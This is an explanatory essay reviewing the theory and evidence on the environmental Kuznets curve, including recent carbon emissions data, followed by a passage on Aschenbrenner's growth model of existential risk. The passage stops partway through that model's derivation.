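# The environmental Kuznets curve and the existential risk Kuznets curve

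## What did Grossman and Krueger find, and why might pollution fall as income rises?

According to the environmental Kuznets curve, a country's pollution rises as its income per person grows from a low level, peaks at a middling income called the turning point, and then falls. The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger introduced the idea in 1991. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential risk and growth* (2020) that the danger of human self-destruction may follow the same path, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The hazard rate is the chance of such a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened so far. Humanity is living in a "time of perils" if the hazard rate is high now but will later become permanently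 low for survivors.

The hope in both papers is that richer societies will pay more for safety. Economists first developed this argument for ordinary pollution, while trying to explain Grossman and Krueger's findings.

### The quarrel over Mexico

The curve is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who in 1955 described income inequality as following a similar pattern, widening in the early stages of development and narrowing later. Levinson (2000), in *The Ups and Downs of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, calls the resemblance superficial, and the two curves have little in common apart from their shape.

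Grossman and Krueger were responding to environmentalists who objected that the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) would make Mexico's economy grow and that growth would pollute its air and water. The objection reflected an older view. Stern (2014) recounts in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve* that, until the 1980s, most environmental thinkers believed damage increases with the scale of economic activity, though a society could choose better or worse technology. During that decade, advocates of sustainable development began to argue that development need not harm the environment. Grossman and Krueger agreed, and to answer NAFTA's critics they compared air pollution measurements from cities around the world with national income per person. Sulphur dioxide and fine smoke rose with income up to roughly $4,000 to $5,000 per person and fell beyond that. Suspended particles seemed to decline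 even at low incomes. Mexico's income per person was then close to the peaks, so Grossman and Krueger argued that further growth would improve its environment.

### The 1995 study

Grossman and Krueger (1994), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, extended the test from air to water; the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 1995, and it is the version that most later work takes as its starting point. The data came from the Global Environmental Monitoring System, a network of measuring stations that the World Health Organization and the United Nations sponsored. For sulphur dioxide alone, Levinson counted 2,401 annual observations in the network's records, from 285 stations in 102 cities and 45 countries. Grossman and Krueger looked at four groups of indicators:

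- concentrations of pollutants in city air;
- the oxygen regime of rivers, that is, how much oxygen the water holds and how heavily waste draws on it;
- contamination of rivers by faeces;
- heavy metals in rivers.

Grossman and Krueger regressed the pollution readings on a cubic polynomial in the country's income per person. They included income from earlier years as well as the current one, because a country's sewers, factories and laws partly reflect what it could afford in the past. Economists call this a reduced-form regression, meaning that it estimates the overall association between income and pollution without showing how one affects the other.

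Grossman and Krueger found that most indicators worsened at first and then improved as income rose. The turning points varied by pollutant, but most came before income reached $8,000 per person (in 1985 dollars). Later researchers re-ran the regressions on updated data and often got different shapes. But Grossman and Krueger's abstract starts with a weaker claim than an inverted U, that they found no evidence of environmental quality deteriorating steadily as economies grow. Levinson thinks this was the real discovery, and that the search for inverted Us distracted people from it.

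Not every indicator followed an inverted U. Some pollutants only fell as income rose, like the suspended particles in the 1991 paper. Levinson offers a sensible explanation: air cannot get cleaner than its natural state, so a pollutant that is now falling must once have risen, presumably before anyone was measuring it. Other fitted curves turned up again at the highest incomes. Grossman and Krueger attribute this to their use of a cubic, which can bend twice, together with the small number of observations from very rich places.

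Grossman and Krueger thought the improvement most likely came through policy and was not automatic. In their view, people ask for cleaner surroundings as they grow richer, and governments respond with stricter rules. The economist Wilfred Beckerman was less careful, writing in 1992 that the best and probably the only way for most countries to attain a decent environment was to become rich.

### How to compute a turning point

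Most later studies use a slightly different equation from Grossman and Krueger's cubic, and the idea of a turning point is easiest to see there. Stern gives the standard form. Write E for pollution per person (or its concentration) and Y for income per person. Then, leaving out the random error,

ln E = c₀ + c₁ ln Y + c₂ (ln Y)²

where c₀ can differ between countries and years. The slope of this curve, c₁ + 2c₂ ln Y, is the percentage change in pollution that goes with a 1 percent rise in income. An inverted U needs a positive c₁ and a negative c₂. Pollution peaks where the slope is zero, which gives

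turning point = exp(−c₁ / 2c₂)

Suppose a researcher estimates c₁ = 8.6 and c₂ = −0.5 (invented numbers). A 1 percent rise in income then goes with 1.7 percent more pollution at an income of $1,000, and 1.3 percent less at $20,000. The turning point is exp(8.6), or about $5,400. If c₁ were 9.1 instead, the turning point would be about $9,000. Because the formula exponentiates a ratio of two estimates, modest errors in either can move the peak a long way, and a poor country's prospects look very different depending on which figure is right.

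### Scale, composition and technique

Grossman and Krueger's NAFTA study popularised a way to explain why the curve might bend, which is to split emissions into three factors. Brock and Taylor (2004) give the algebra in *Economic Growth and the Environment*. An industry's emissions equal its emissions per dollar of output, times its share of national output, times national output. Total emissions are the sum across all industries, so any change in them has to come from at least one of these factors.

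The scale effect is the extra pollution from producing more with the same methods and the same mix of goods. The composition effect comes from a change in the mix, say from steel towards banking. The technique effect comes from a change in emissions per dollar of output within each industry, through filters, cleaner fuel or better processes.

Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, half from industry, which emits 1 kilogram of pollution per dollar, and half from services, which emit 0.1 kilograms per dollar. Total emissions are 55 kilograms. If output doubles and nothing else changes, emissions rise to 110 kilograms. If industry's share of the larger economy then falls to 30 percent, emissions drop to 74 kilograms. If both sectors also halve their emissions per dollar, the total drops to 37 kilograms, which is less than the economy emitted before it doubled in size.

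The composition effect cannot limit pollution forever if the economy keeps growing. Even if this economy gave up industry, its services would emit 55 kilograms again once output reached $550. Brock and Taylor prove that if every activity pollutes at least a little per dollar, pollution can stay bounded under endless growth only if emissions per dollar fall towards zero. A rich country may also clean up by buying its steel from a poorer one, but the poorest countries will have nobody to pass their dirty industries on to.

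In the United States, changes in technique seem to account for most of the fall in emissions per dollar of output. According to Brock and Taylor, real output grew 8.6-fold between 1940 and 1998, while emissions per dollar fell by perhaps 88 percent for sulphur, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds. These changes nearly cancelled out, so total emissions of these pollutants were about the same in 1998 as in 1940, after peaking in between. Nitrogen oxide emissions per dollar fell by only about 60 percent, so their total more than tripled.

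Lead provides clearer evidence of the policy response that Grossman and Krueger suspected. Brock and Taylor highlight a 1998 study by Hilton and Levinson, who followed 48 countries from 1972 to 1992. Richer countries burned more petrol (the scale effect) but put less lead in each gallon (the technique effect). Lead emissions simply rose with income in the data up to 1983, and only after that did they rise and then fall. Higher incomes alone had not been enough to bring emissions down. People also had to know that lead damages health, which had become widely known by the 1980s.

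### Stokey's explanation

To explain the technique effect, we also need to explain why people would give up consumption for cleaner production, and give up more as they get richer. Nancy Stokey gave the best-known explanation in *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998). An extra unit of consumption is worth a great deal to the poor, so they tolerate pollution. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them, and at some point they would rather give some of it up for cleaner air.

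The argument depends mainly on how fast the value of extra consumption drops as people get richer. Economists measure this by the curvature of utility, γ. When consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of one more unit falls by γ percent. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar. With γ = 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter.

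An example much simpler than Stokey's model, with invented numbers, is enough to follow the logic. Let A be the most that society could consume with its present technology, and let x be the share of A that it does consume. It gives up the rest for the sake of cleaner methods. Consumption is A·x and pollution is A·x². Better technology with x fixed therefore raises pollution in proportion, while a 1 percent cut in x lowers it by about 2 percent. In the notation of elasticities, a = 1 for technology and b = 2 for x. Society chooses x, which cannot exceed 1, to maximise

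−1/(A·x) − 0.005·A·x²

The first term is the value of consumption when γ = 2. It is negative, but this doesn't matter because it still rises with consumption. The second term is the harm from pollution.

When γ = 2, giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers utility by 0.01 divided by consumption, so the loss shrinks as people get richer. In return, pollution falls by 2 percent, which raises utility by 0.0001 times the level of pollution. At A = 5, with nothing spent on abatement, the loss is 0.002 and the gain is 0.0005, so nobody would make the trade. At A = 10, the two are equal. Beyond that point, society abates just enough to keep them equal, so consumption times pollution is always 100.

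| Technology (A) | Share consumed (x) | Consumption | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 20 | 5 |
| 640 | 0.0625 | 40 | 2.5 |

As consumption grows, pollution rises in a straight line to 10 and then turns sharply down, so the curve looks more like an upside-down V than an upside-down U. Stokey's basic model has the same kink. It also implies that the pollution on the way up is not a mistake, which people worried about poor countries may not like. Below A = 10, society would choose an even dirtier method if one existed that yielded more goods.

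If utility is instead logarithmic (γ = 1) and everything else stays the same, giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers utility by the same 0.01 whether people are rich or poor. Pollution then rises to 100 and stays there, however far technology advances. If γ is below 1, pollution never stops rising. Brock and Taylor report the same threshold for Stokey's full growth model, where emissions fall in the long run if and only if γ is greater than 1.

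The threshold is exactly 1 because Stokey's equations, like the example above, assume that σ, which measures how easily other inputs can replace pollution in production, is 1. Stern sets out a more general result by Pasten and Figueroa, in which pollution falls with growth only if γ exceeds 1/σ. If σ were 0.5, γ would have to exceed 2. The result also implies that when γ and σ are both constant, pollution can only move in one direction, so the hump arises because x has an upper limit, which makes pollution rise at first.

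The theory's weakness is that it implies far more spending on abatement than we observe. At A = 80 the society in the table forgoes three quarters of what it could consume, and at A = 640 it forgoes fifteen sixteenths. Brock and Taylor raise this objection to Stokey's own model, in which the share of potential output spent on abatement approaches 100 percent. Rich countries have actually spent about 1 to 2 percent of national income on pollution control, though the figure for the United States is somewhat lower than it would be if the country had not shed some of its dirtiest industries. Using the parameter values Stokey chose to reproduce the curve, Brock and Taylor found that income per person grew by 1.6 percent a year, compared with 4 percent without pollution policy. They conclude that technical progress, which Stokey's model leaves out, must have been making clean-up cheaper. That seems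 right, and it is compatible with the basic idea about tastes, but it means that tastes explain much less of the fall in pollution than the theory supposed.

### Cheaper clean-up at scale

Andreoni and Levinson (2001), in *The simple analytics of the environmental Kuznets curve*, derive the same hump from a different source, increasing returns to abatement. They give the example of sweeping a dusty floor. If the dust is twice as thick and someone sweeps for twice as long at the same pace, they remove four times as much dust. Similarly, a smokestack scrubber is expensive to install but cheap to run, so it is worth having only where there is plenty of smoke.

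In the simplest version of their model, one person divides an income M between consumption and cleaning. Each unit consumed causes a unit of pollution. Suppose cleaning removes an amount equal to consumption times spending on cleaning, so that doubling both quadruples the amount removed. The person then does best by splitting income equally between the two, which leaves pollution of M/2 − M²/4. Pollution rises with income until M = 1, where it is 1/4, and then falls to zero at M = 2. If doubling both only doubled the amount removed, pollution would never fall as income rose.

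Andreoni and Levinson cite engineering studies which suggest that controlling some pollutants has increasing returns. In the simple version of their model, utility is linear in consumption, so an extra unit is worth as much to the rich as to the poor, and γ is zero. In Stokey's model such people would never clean up, but in Andreoni and Levinson's, pollution still rises and then falls. A country's pollution can therefore follow the curve even if its people's γ is not above 1, as Stokey's mechanism requires it to be.

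## Has the pattern held up in later data?

Stokey, like Andreoni and Levinson, was explaining a hump that economists later had trouble finding again. The best-known attempt to find it is *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2002), by Harbaugh, Levinson (the same one who worked on the theory) and Wilson.

### Corrected data, different curves

By the late 1990s, the people maintaining the monitoring network's records had revised many old readings and added new ones. For sulphur dioxide, the number of usable observations rose from 1,352 to 2,381, covering 25 more cities and ten more years. Of the 488 smoke readings that Grossman and Krueger had used, 76 were obvious duplicates. Harbaugh and colleagues matched old sulphur dioxide readings to new ones for the same place and year where they could. The matched readings should have been identical, but the correlation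 between them was only 0.75.

Harbaugh and colleagues first ran Grossman and Krueger's equation on the original data and got the original peak, at an income of about $4,000 per person. They then replaced the original readings with the corrected ones, keeping the same equation, cities and years. Sulphur dioxide now fell with income until about $7,000, rose until about $14,000, and fell again. The new curve sloped up over most of the range where the old one had sloped down. When they added the new cities and years, the peak moved to about $20,000, higher than the income of any country in the data.

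The earlier results held up better for the other two pollutants. Smoke still followed an inverted U, peaking at an income near $6,000, and suspended particles still fell as income rose.

There is no theoretical basis for choosing one equation, so Harbaugh and colleagues tried a range of reasonable ones. They averaged past income over ten years instead of three, added trade and democracy as variables, and allowed for permanent differences between monitoring stations. For sulphur dioxide, most versions gave a U rather than an inverted U, with its lowest point near $10,000. Using the logarithm of pollution brought back a peak near $3,000. Smoke kept its inverted U. Suspended particles, which had only fallen with income under the original equation, now showed one too. For both pollutants, the location of the peak varied widely between equations. The 95 percent confidence band around the whole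 sulphur dioxide curve was wide enough to contain a line that only rose, a line that only fell, a U and an inverted U.

The choice of countries also affected the results. The United States and Canada supplied almost a third of the sulphur dioxide readings. Estimated pollution fell steadily with income when they were excluded, but rose steadily with income when only they were included, even though their air was getting cleaner. The rise appeared because the equation represented the effect of time as a straight line, while sulphur dioxide in North America had fallen quickly at first and slowly later. The mismatch showed up in the estimates as an effect of income.

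Harbaugh and colleagues claim only that their equations are no more arbitrary than the earlier ones. They allow that there may be a hump that a few noisy monitoring stations cannot reveal. They also found no evidence that growth must make air dirtier. But the estimated turning point is no guide to when a poor country's air will improve, because cleaning the data moved it from $4,000 to $20,000.

### When two trends look like a relationship

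Even with a well-chosen trend line, income and emissions are hard to compare over time because both drift. Each year's level is last year's plus some change, and later years rarely undo the change. Statisticians call such a series integrated. Over a few decades, two integrated series each tend to wander a long way, so they can look closely related even if they have nothing to do with each other. The usual significance tests don't protect against this, because they assume that departures from the average soon die away.

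Stern (2015), in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, cites an experiment in which Verbeke and De Clercq generated many artificial integrated series, unrelated by construction, and looked for inverted Us between them. They found an inverted U in 40 percent of cases.

A researcher can guard against this by testing for cointegration, which means checking whether two drifting series keep returning to a stable relationship with each other. Perman and Stern did so for sulphur emissions in 74 countries between 1960 and 1990. Using standard tests, they found cointegration in only about half of the individual countries, and many of those had a U-shaped curve instead of an inverted U. The tests also firmly rejected a single curve for all countries, which a researcher would need in order to predict Mexico's future from Germany's past.

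Two other problems made the early results too optimistic. First, most of the early studies relied heavily on rich countries. Stern and Common put the turning point for sulphur emissions at $9,000 in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, but at over $100,000 in a sample with a wider range of incomes. Second, Grossman and Krueger measured concentrations in city air rather than total national emissions. Industry and people crowd into a few cities early in development and spread out later, so city air can improve while national emissions are still rising. In a 1994 study based on emissions, Selden and Song found a turning point of $10,391 for sulphur dioxide.

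Stern's later work sidesteps the drifting series. He and his colleagues take one observation per country, the average yearly growth of its emissions per person over several decades, and relate it to the average growth of its income per person. Leaving out the control variables and the starting level of emissions, the core of the equation is

growth of E = β₀ + β₁ × (growth of Y) + β₂ × (growth of Y) × (ln Y₀)

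where ln Y₀ is the logarithm of starting income, measured from the average across countries. β₀ is how fast emissions change in an average country that does not grow at all. β₁ is the percentage rise in emissions that goes with 1 percent more income, again for an average country. If β₂ is negative, that response weakens as countries get richer, and the turning point is the income at which it reaches zero.

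For carbon dioxide β₁ was 0.89 and for sulphur dioxide 0.85, so emissions grew almost as fast as income. The response was weaker in richer countries, but it would reach zero only at $2.6 million per person for carbon dioxide and $101,000 for sulphur dioxide. The standard errors on both figures are larger than the figures themselves, so the only safe conclusion is that the peaks lie beyond the incomes in the data. Concentrations of fine particles, by contrast, had a turning point of about $7,000, close to average income, though this estimate is also imprecise.

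| Sulphur dioxide estimate | What it measures | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman and Krueger's data | City air | $4,000 |
| Same cities and years, corrected | City air | $13,700 |
| All corrected and added readings | City air | $20,100 |
| Stern and Common, OECD only | Emissions | $9,000 |
| Selden and Song | Emissions | $10,400 |
| Stern and Common, wider sample | Emissions | Over $100,000 |
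| Long-run growth rates | Emissions | $101,000 |

(The studies use prices of different years, so only the large gaps mean anything.)

Stern thinks that pollution data showed a hump, even though growth raises emissions nearly everywhere, because rich countries grow slowly. His β₀ for sulphur is about −1 percent a year, which is the effect of cleaner methods that arrive whether or not a country grows. If a country of average income grows by 1 percent a year, growth adds 0.85 percent to its sulphur emissions and cleaner methods cut them by 1 percent, so emissions fall slightly. If it grows by 5 percent a year, they rise by more than 3 percent. Middle-income countries have often grown fast and rich ones slowly, so a chart of pollution against income can rise and then fall.

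This explains sulphur well but carbon poorly, since β₀ for carbon was indistinguishable from zero. β₀ covers everything that does not depend on a country's own growth, including scrubbers it buys from abroad. If rich countries developed those scrubbers because they were rich, wealth did reduce pollution, but Stern's method would count the reduction in poorer countries as an effect of time. He also reports Vollebergh and colleagues' point that separating income from time in regressions like the standard one requires some assumption. His estimates are therefore good evidence against the idea that a country's own growth cleans up its emissions, but weaker evidence against the idea that a richer world invents cleaner machines.

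### Local harm and global harm

Sulphur dioxide and smoke do much of their damage near the chimney. When a government makes power stations fit scrubbers, its citizens bear the cost but also breathe the cleaner air. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so other countries share the benefit of any cut. In an invented example, cutting a tonne costs $40 and prevents $100 of harm worldwide, 5 percent of which would fall on the country making the cut. The cut is well worth making for the world, but the country would spend $40 to save itself $5, so it would do better to leave the cutting to others.

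Levinson gives this free-rider problem as the likely reason why carbon dioxide was the main exception in early studies, with emissions predicted to peak only at incomes far beyond any realistic level. It may not be the whole reason, because Nemat Shafik, whose work for the World Bank helped make the curve famous, found that municipal waste also rose steadily with income, even though it is a local problem. Perhaps people will pay to have rubbish taken away but not to produce less of it. In 2014 Chow and Li claimed conclusive evidence for a carbon curve because they had estimated its bend very precisely. But Stern calculated that the average turning point in their sample was $378,000 per person, which is also far beyond any realistic income.

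The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), a yearly tally by an international team of scientists, projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by about 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The likely range runs from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. Much of the drop comes from oil, after the conflict in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, while emissions from coal are still rising. Including deforestation and other changes in land use, total emissions will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes. The increase comes entirely from land use, mostly because of peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

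Fossil emissions fell after the Soviet Union broke up, during the financial crisis and during the pandemic, and each time they later climbed to new highs. A one-year dip during an oil shock therefore does not establish a turning point. The slowdown over the past decade is better evidence of one. Total emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year in that period, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before, and solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Fossil emissions will fall this year in China, the United States, the European Union and Japan, but rise by 4.4 percent in India.

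Some countries have gone further and cut emissions for years while their economies grew. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, counts 40 economies with a statistically significant fall between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. Together, the 40 produce 26 percent of the world's fossil emissions. The count rises to 59 for 2019 to 2025, though not all of those declines are statistically significant. Reccessary's *Global Carbon Budget 2025 shows rising emissions amid progress from 35 countries* (2025) includes Australia, Germany and New Zealand in the previous year's list.

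These counts cover emissions inside each country's borders, and critics reply that rich countries have moved their dirty production abroad. Parrique (2026), in *A response to Corinne Le Quéré*, used a trade database to work out the emissions caused by what the 59 listed countries consume, wherever the goods were made. The database covers 35 of them individually. Thirty are net importers of emissions, and in nine the consumption footprint rose between 2019 and 2024 while emissions at home fell. Belgium's footprint rose by 8 percent, Austria's by 5 percent and Australia's by 3 percent.

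The nine reversals are a real correction, but they are about a quarter of the cases Parrique could test. The figure of 30 net importers is weaker evidence for his argument than it seems. A country can be a net importer of emissions every year and still cut its footprint, and it can be a net importer simply because foreign factories make the same goods by dirtier methods. Parrique also cites a study by Hubacek and colleagues, which found that 32 countries grew their economies from 2015 to 2018 while cutting emissions from production, and 23 did so while cutting emissions from consumption, which include those from imported goods.

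The evidence on trade supports the same conclusion for older kinds of pollution. Alexianu reports in *Is green growth possible?* that Levinson found offshoring explains only about 10 percent of the clean-up of American manufacturing, and technology explains the rest. Other researchers have found larger effects, but Stern's review concludes that offshoring has played a weak role, if any.

### Income, power and policy

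If better technology caused most of the fall in pollution, somebody still had to make firms use it. Grossman and Krueger thought governments did this because richer citizens demanded it. Torras and Boyce (1998), in *Income, inequality, and pollution*, asked whether citizens need higher incomes or more political power to get governments to respond.

Torras and Boyce start from the idea that when a factory does not clean up, its owners earn more and its customers pay less, while its neighbours are harmed. They suppose that governments weigh each person's gain or loss by that person's power. For example, a polluting factory might bring its owner a benefit of 6 and do harm of 1 to each of ten neighbours. The harm outweighs the benefit by 10 to 6 if everyone counts equally, but the benefit outweighs the harm by 12 to 10 if the owner counts double. On this view, pollution should be worse where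 power is less equal, whatever the average income.

To test this, Torras and Boyce used readings of five air and water pollutants from the same monitoring network and national figures for access to safe water and sanitation. They first related each indicator to income alone and got results much like Grossman and Krueger's. Then they added income inequality, adult literacy, and a 12-point score for political rights and civil liberties, and estimated the effects separately for countries with incomes above and below $5,000 per person.

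In the poorer group, a better rights score was associated with cleaner air and water on all five pollutants. Each extra point was associated with about 5 micrograms less sulphur dioxide per cubic metre, compared with an average reading of 33. Literacy also helped on most measures. The results for income inequality were contradictory, which Torras and Boyce blame on poor data. Once they included these variables, income no longer had a statistically significant effect on smoke or heavy particles. It still had one on sulphur dioxide, and the income at which sulphur dioxide peaked fell only slightly, from $3,890 to $3,360.

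Torras and Boyce had more than a thousand sulphur dioxide readings but only one rights score per country, from at most 42 countries, so they could not rule out that some other lasting feature of a country, such as a competent civil service, produced both the liberties and the clean air. The scores also dated from 1995, after the pollution data end. Harbaugh and colleagues' regressions help with the first problem because they compare each monitoring station with itself over time. A rise of one point on a ten-point democracy scale was associated with roughly 3 micrograms less sulphur dioxide, and the estimate was negative in every version that included the democracy score, while the turning points varied widely.

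Income can still matter. If growth pays for schools, and people who can read organise against polluters, then holding literacy constant hides part of growth's effect. But it matters a great deal to a poor country whether it can have schools, rights and regulations before its income rises.

The evidence suggests that poor countries can often act on pollution before they become rich. Stern finds that technology spreads from rich countries to poorer ones with fairly short lags. By the early 1990s, most rich countries and many poor ones had taken most of the lead out of petrol, though practice varied far more among the poor countries. Stern also objects to Stokey's assumption that countries adopt no environmental policy until they reach a certain income, because developing countries plainly have adopted some. Alexianu cites an argument by Dasgupta and colleagues that, with the right policies,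 today's developing countries could follow a lower and flatter curve than the rich countries did. Waiting for growth to reduce pollution could take much longer. Using turning points from earlier studies, Cole and Neumayer project that most kinds of pollution in Africa would keep rising until after 2100 even with optimistic growth.

### How much of the curve survives

Levinson accepts most of the statistical criticism, some of which is his own, but thinks it misses the point. He argues that finding places where pollution fell as the economy grew is enough to refute the old view that growth always means more pollution, even without a curve for all countries. Comparing rich and poor countries in a single year does not show that any country became cleaner. A simple average of a country's monitoring stations does not show this either, because governments tend to put the first stations in the dirtiest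 places and later ones in cleaner places, so adding stations can lower the average even if pollution has not changed.

Levinson looked at the 22 American stations that measured sulphur dioxide continuously from 1979 to 1992, and found that their average reading fell while national income rose. He reports similar trends in other industrial countries, though with fewer stations. The American result also counts against Torras and Boyce's worry that sulphur dioxide might rise again in rich countries. Their fitted curves turned up at around $15,000 per person, but sulphur dioxide was still falling in the United States, which was among the richest countries in the data.

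Levinson adds that even a genuine hump would not show whether a country's policies were good. Households choose dirtier and then cleaner cooking fuels as they get richer, and since they breathe their own smoke, their choices may be sensible at every stage. In other models, the same hump appears because governments fail to control pollution until late. The shape of the curve is therefore far from enough to support Beckerman's advice to get rich and let the environment follow.

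Levinson's modest claim is well supported, and the case for it has grown stronger since he made it, because dozens of countries have now cut even carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew. There is also good evidence that cleaner technology caused most of the fall in pollution, and reasonable evidence that regulation and political rights hastened it. The evidence for a common turning point is weak for every pollutant, and it is doubtful that a country's own growth lowers its emissions if policy and technology stay the same. The record is weakest for pollution that mainly harms other people. More than three decades after research on the curve began, growth in the world's carbon dioxide emissions has slowed, but emissions have not clearly peaked.

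## How does Aschenbrenner's model carry the curve over to existential risk?

Stokey's idea is that richer people will give up more consumption for cleaner air, and Aschenbrenner applies it to survival. Pollution makes each year somewhat worse, but an existential catastrophe ends all future welfare at once, so the model needs a theory of how much consumption people will give up to stay alive. The simulations and proofs are in Aschenbrenner's September 2019 draft, and the abstract of the 2020 working paper gives the same qualitative conclusions.

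### Two sectors and a hazard rate

The economy has a consumption sector, which produces C, and a safety sector, which produces H. Safety output is anything that makes catastrophe less likely, such as treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons or laboratory protections that stop an engineered virus from escaping. Each sector employs workers, who make goods, and scientists, who find ideas that make the sector's workers more productive. Society chooses how many people do research and how to divide workers and scientists between the sectors. Population grows at a steady rate, and since more people find more ideas, population growth ultimately drives economic growth.

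The two outputs determine the danger:

hazard rate = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

One percent more consumption output (C) raises the hazard rate by ε percent, and 1 percent more safety output (H) lowers it by β percent. If both grow by 1 percent, the hazard rate changes by ε − β percent, which is the net scale effect of risk. C and H are totals, not amounts per person, because Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on the total number of warheads.

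The chance that humanity never destroys itself is then

survival probability = e^(−cumulative risk)

where cumulative risk is the area under the hazard rate over all future time. A constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year adds 1 to cumulative risk every thousand years. Humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000, and no chance of lasting forever. If the hazard rate instead started at 0.1 percent and fell by 1 percent of its value each year, the whole area would be only 0.1, and the chance of long-run survival would be about 90 percent.

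If the hazard rate falls towards zero too slowly, an existential catastrophe is still certain to happen eventually. For example, if the rate is 0.1 percent in year 100, 0.05 percent in year 200, 0.025 percent in year 400, and so on, each doubling of elapsed time adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard, which therefore grows without limit.

Aschenbrenner first considers a society that always assigns the same share of its people to safety work. Both outputs then grow at the same rate in the long run, so the path of the hazard rate depends on the sign of ε − β. If ε is below β, it falls exponentially and survival is possible. If they are equal, it stays constant, and if ε is larger, it rises forever. With the values that Aschenbrenner later simulates (ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3), the hazard rate would double about every 250 years. To survive, society would then have to keep moving people into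 safety work.

### Why richer people pay more for life

The reason they might do so comes from research on health care. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2005), Hall and Jones wanted to explain why health's share of American spending rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. They argue that extra consumption loses value as people get richer but an extra year of life still brings a full year of enjoyment, so spending on a longer life becomes the better use of their money. In *Life and Growth* (2011), Jones built this argument into a growth model with separate consumption and life-saving sectors, and Aschenbrenner adapted that model.

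All of them write the utility of a year with consumption c as ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where ū is a constant. In most of economics a constant like this makes no difference to anyone's choices. Here it does, because the models count death as zero, so the level of utility decides how much a year of life is worth. To express that worth in money, divide the year's utility by the value of an extra unit of consumption. Dividing again by consumption gives

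value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

When γ is above 1, the exponent on c is positive, so the value of life grows faster than consumption. (At γ = 1 the right-hand side becomes ū plus the logarithm of c.) Aschenbrenner's benchmark is a person who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000, which is four times as much. Starting from there, the formula gives these multiples:

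| Yearly consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $80,000 | 3 | 5.4 | 10 | 19 |
| $320,000 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 22 | 79 |

The evidence leans towards γ above 1 but does not settle the question. Jones reports that studies of asset prices and labour supply often find values above 1.5, but that studies of how people shift their spending over time disagree, and some imply a value below 1. Direct evidence on the value of life is also mixed. A comparison across many studies found that it rises less than in proportion to income, while two studies that followed it over time found that it rises about twice as fast as income. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the growth in what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death to estimate that lifetime utility has risen more than fivefold since 1940. Conventional calculations with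 a stable utility function of the kind used here imply that it roughly doubled. But the paper's estimate becomes a fall of more than half if the right interest rate is 4 percentage points higher, so it is weak evidence about the shape of utility.

Jones also found that health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, the kind of shift the theory predicts. However, patients pay for their own life-saving treatment, whereas most of the benefit from preventing a global catastrophe goes to people other than those who pay for it.

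### From the value of life to the hazard rate

In the version of the model that Aschenbrenner cares about most, society divides its people in the best way by its own lights. Let D be the hazard rate times the value of all remaining life, with that value again measured as a multiple of yearly consumption. The best division of workers is

safety workers ÷ consumption workers = βD / (1 − εD)

The numerator reflects the value of extra safety, and the denominator reflects the value of extra consumption minus the danger it creates. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, about 5 percent of workers are in safety when D is 0.16, and 75 percent are when D is 2. As D approaches 1/ε, or 2.5, nearly everyone works in safety. D can't go higher, because more consumption would then do more harm than good.

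If ε is moderately above β, D does approach this ceiling and stay there. Since D is the hazard rate times the value of life, the hazard rate must then fall exactly as fast as the value of life rises. This is why survival depends on γ:

- If γ is above 1, the value of life grows exponentially relative to consumption, so the hazard rate falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite.
- If γ is exactly 1, the value of life grows only in a straight line over time. The hazard rate falls to zero, but in the slow way that still makes catastrophe certain.
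- If γ is below 1, the value of life stops rising relative to consumption, and the hazard rate settles at a positive level.

None of this requires people to care much about the distant future. People in the model are impatient, with the simulation discounting future welfare by 2 percent a year, and they ignore the growing number of people who will be alive later. Impatience lowers the value of remaining life, but that value still rises with consumption.

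Aschenbrenner compares two ways of making people care more about safety: lowering the discount rate and raising consumption. Once people are fairly well off and the hazard rate is low, halving the discount rate doubles their concern for safety, while doubling consumption multiplies it by 2^(γ−1). If γ is 2, doubling consumption has the same effect as cutting the discount rate from 2 percent to 1 percent. If γ is barely above 1, growth has little effect. At a γ of 1.1, doubling consumption does only as much as cutting the rate from 2 percent to 1.87 percent.

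### When survival is impossible

A society that badly wants safety may still fail to get it, because how much it can achieve depends on the returns to research. The model measures these returns by αλ/(1−φ), the percentage by which output per worker eventually rises when the number of scientists rises by 1 percent. Here α is how strongly ideas raise output per worker, λ is how much extra scientists add to the flow of ideas, and φ is how much existing ideas help in finding new ones.

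Imagine that almost everyone works on safety and that consumption per person has stopped growing. If population rises by 1 percent, the larger scale of the economy raises the hazard rate by ε − β percent. The extra scientists eventually lower it by β times αλ/(1−φ) percent. The first effect is larger whenever

(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1−φ)

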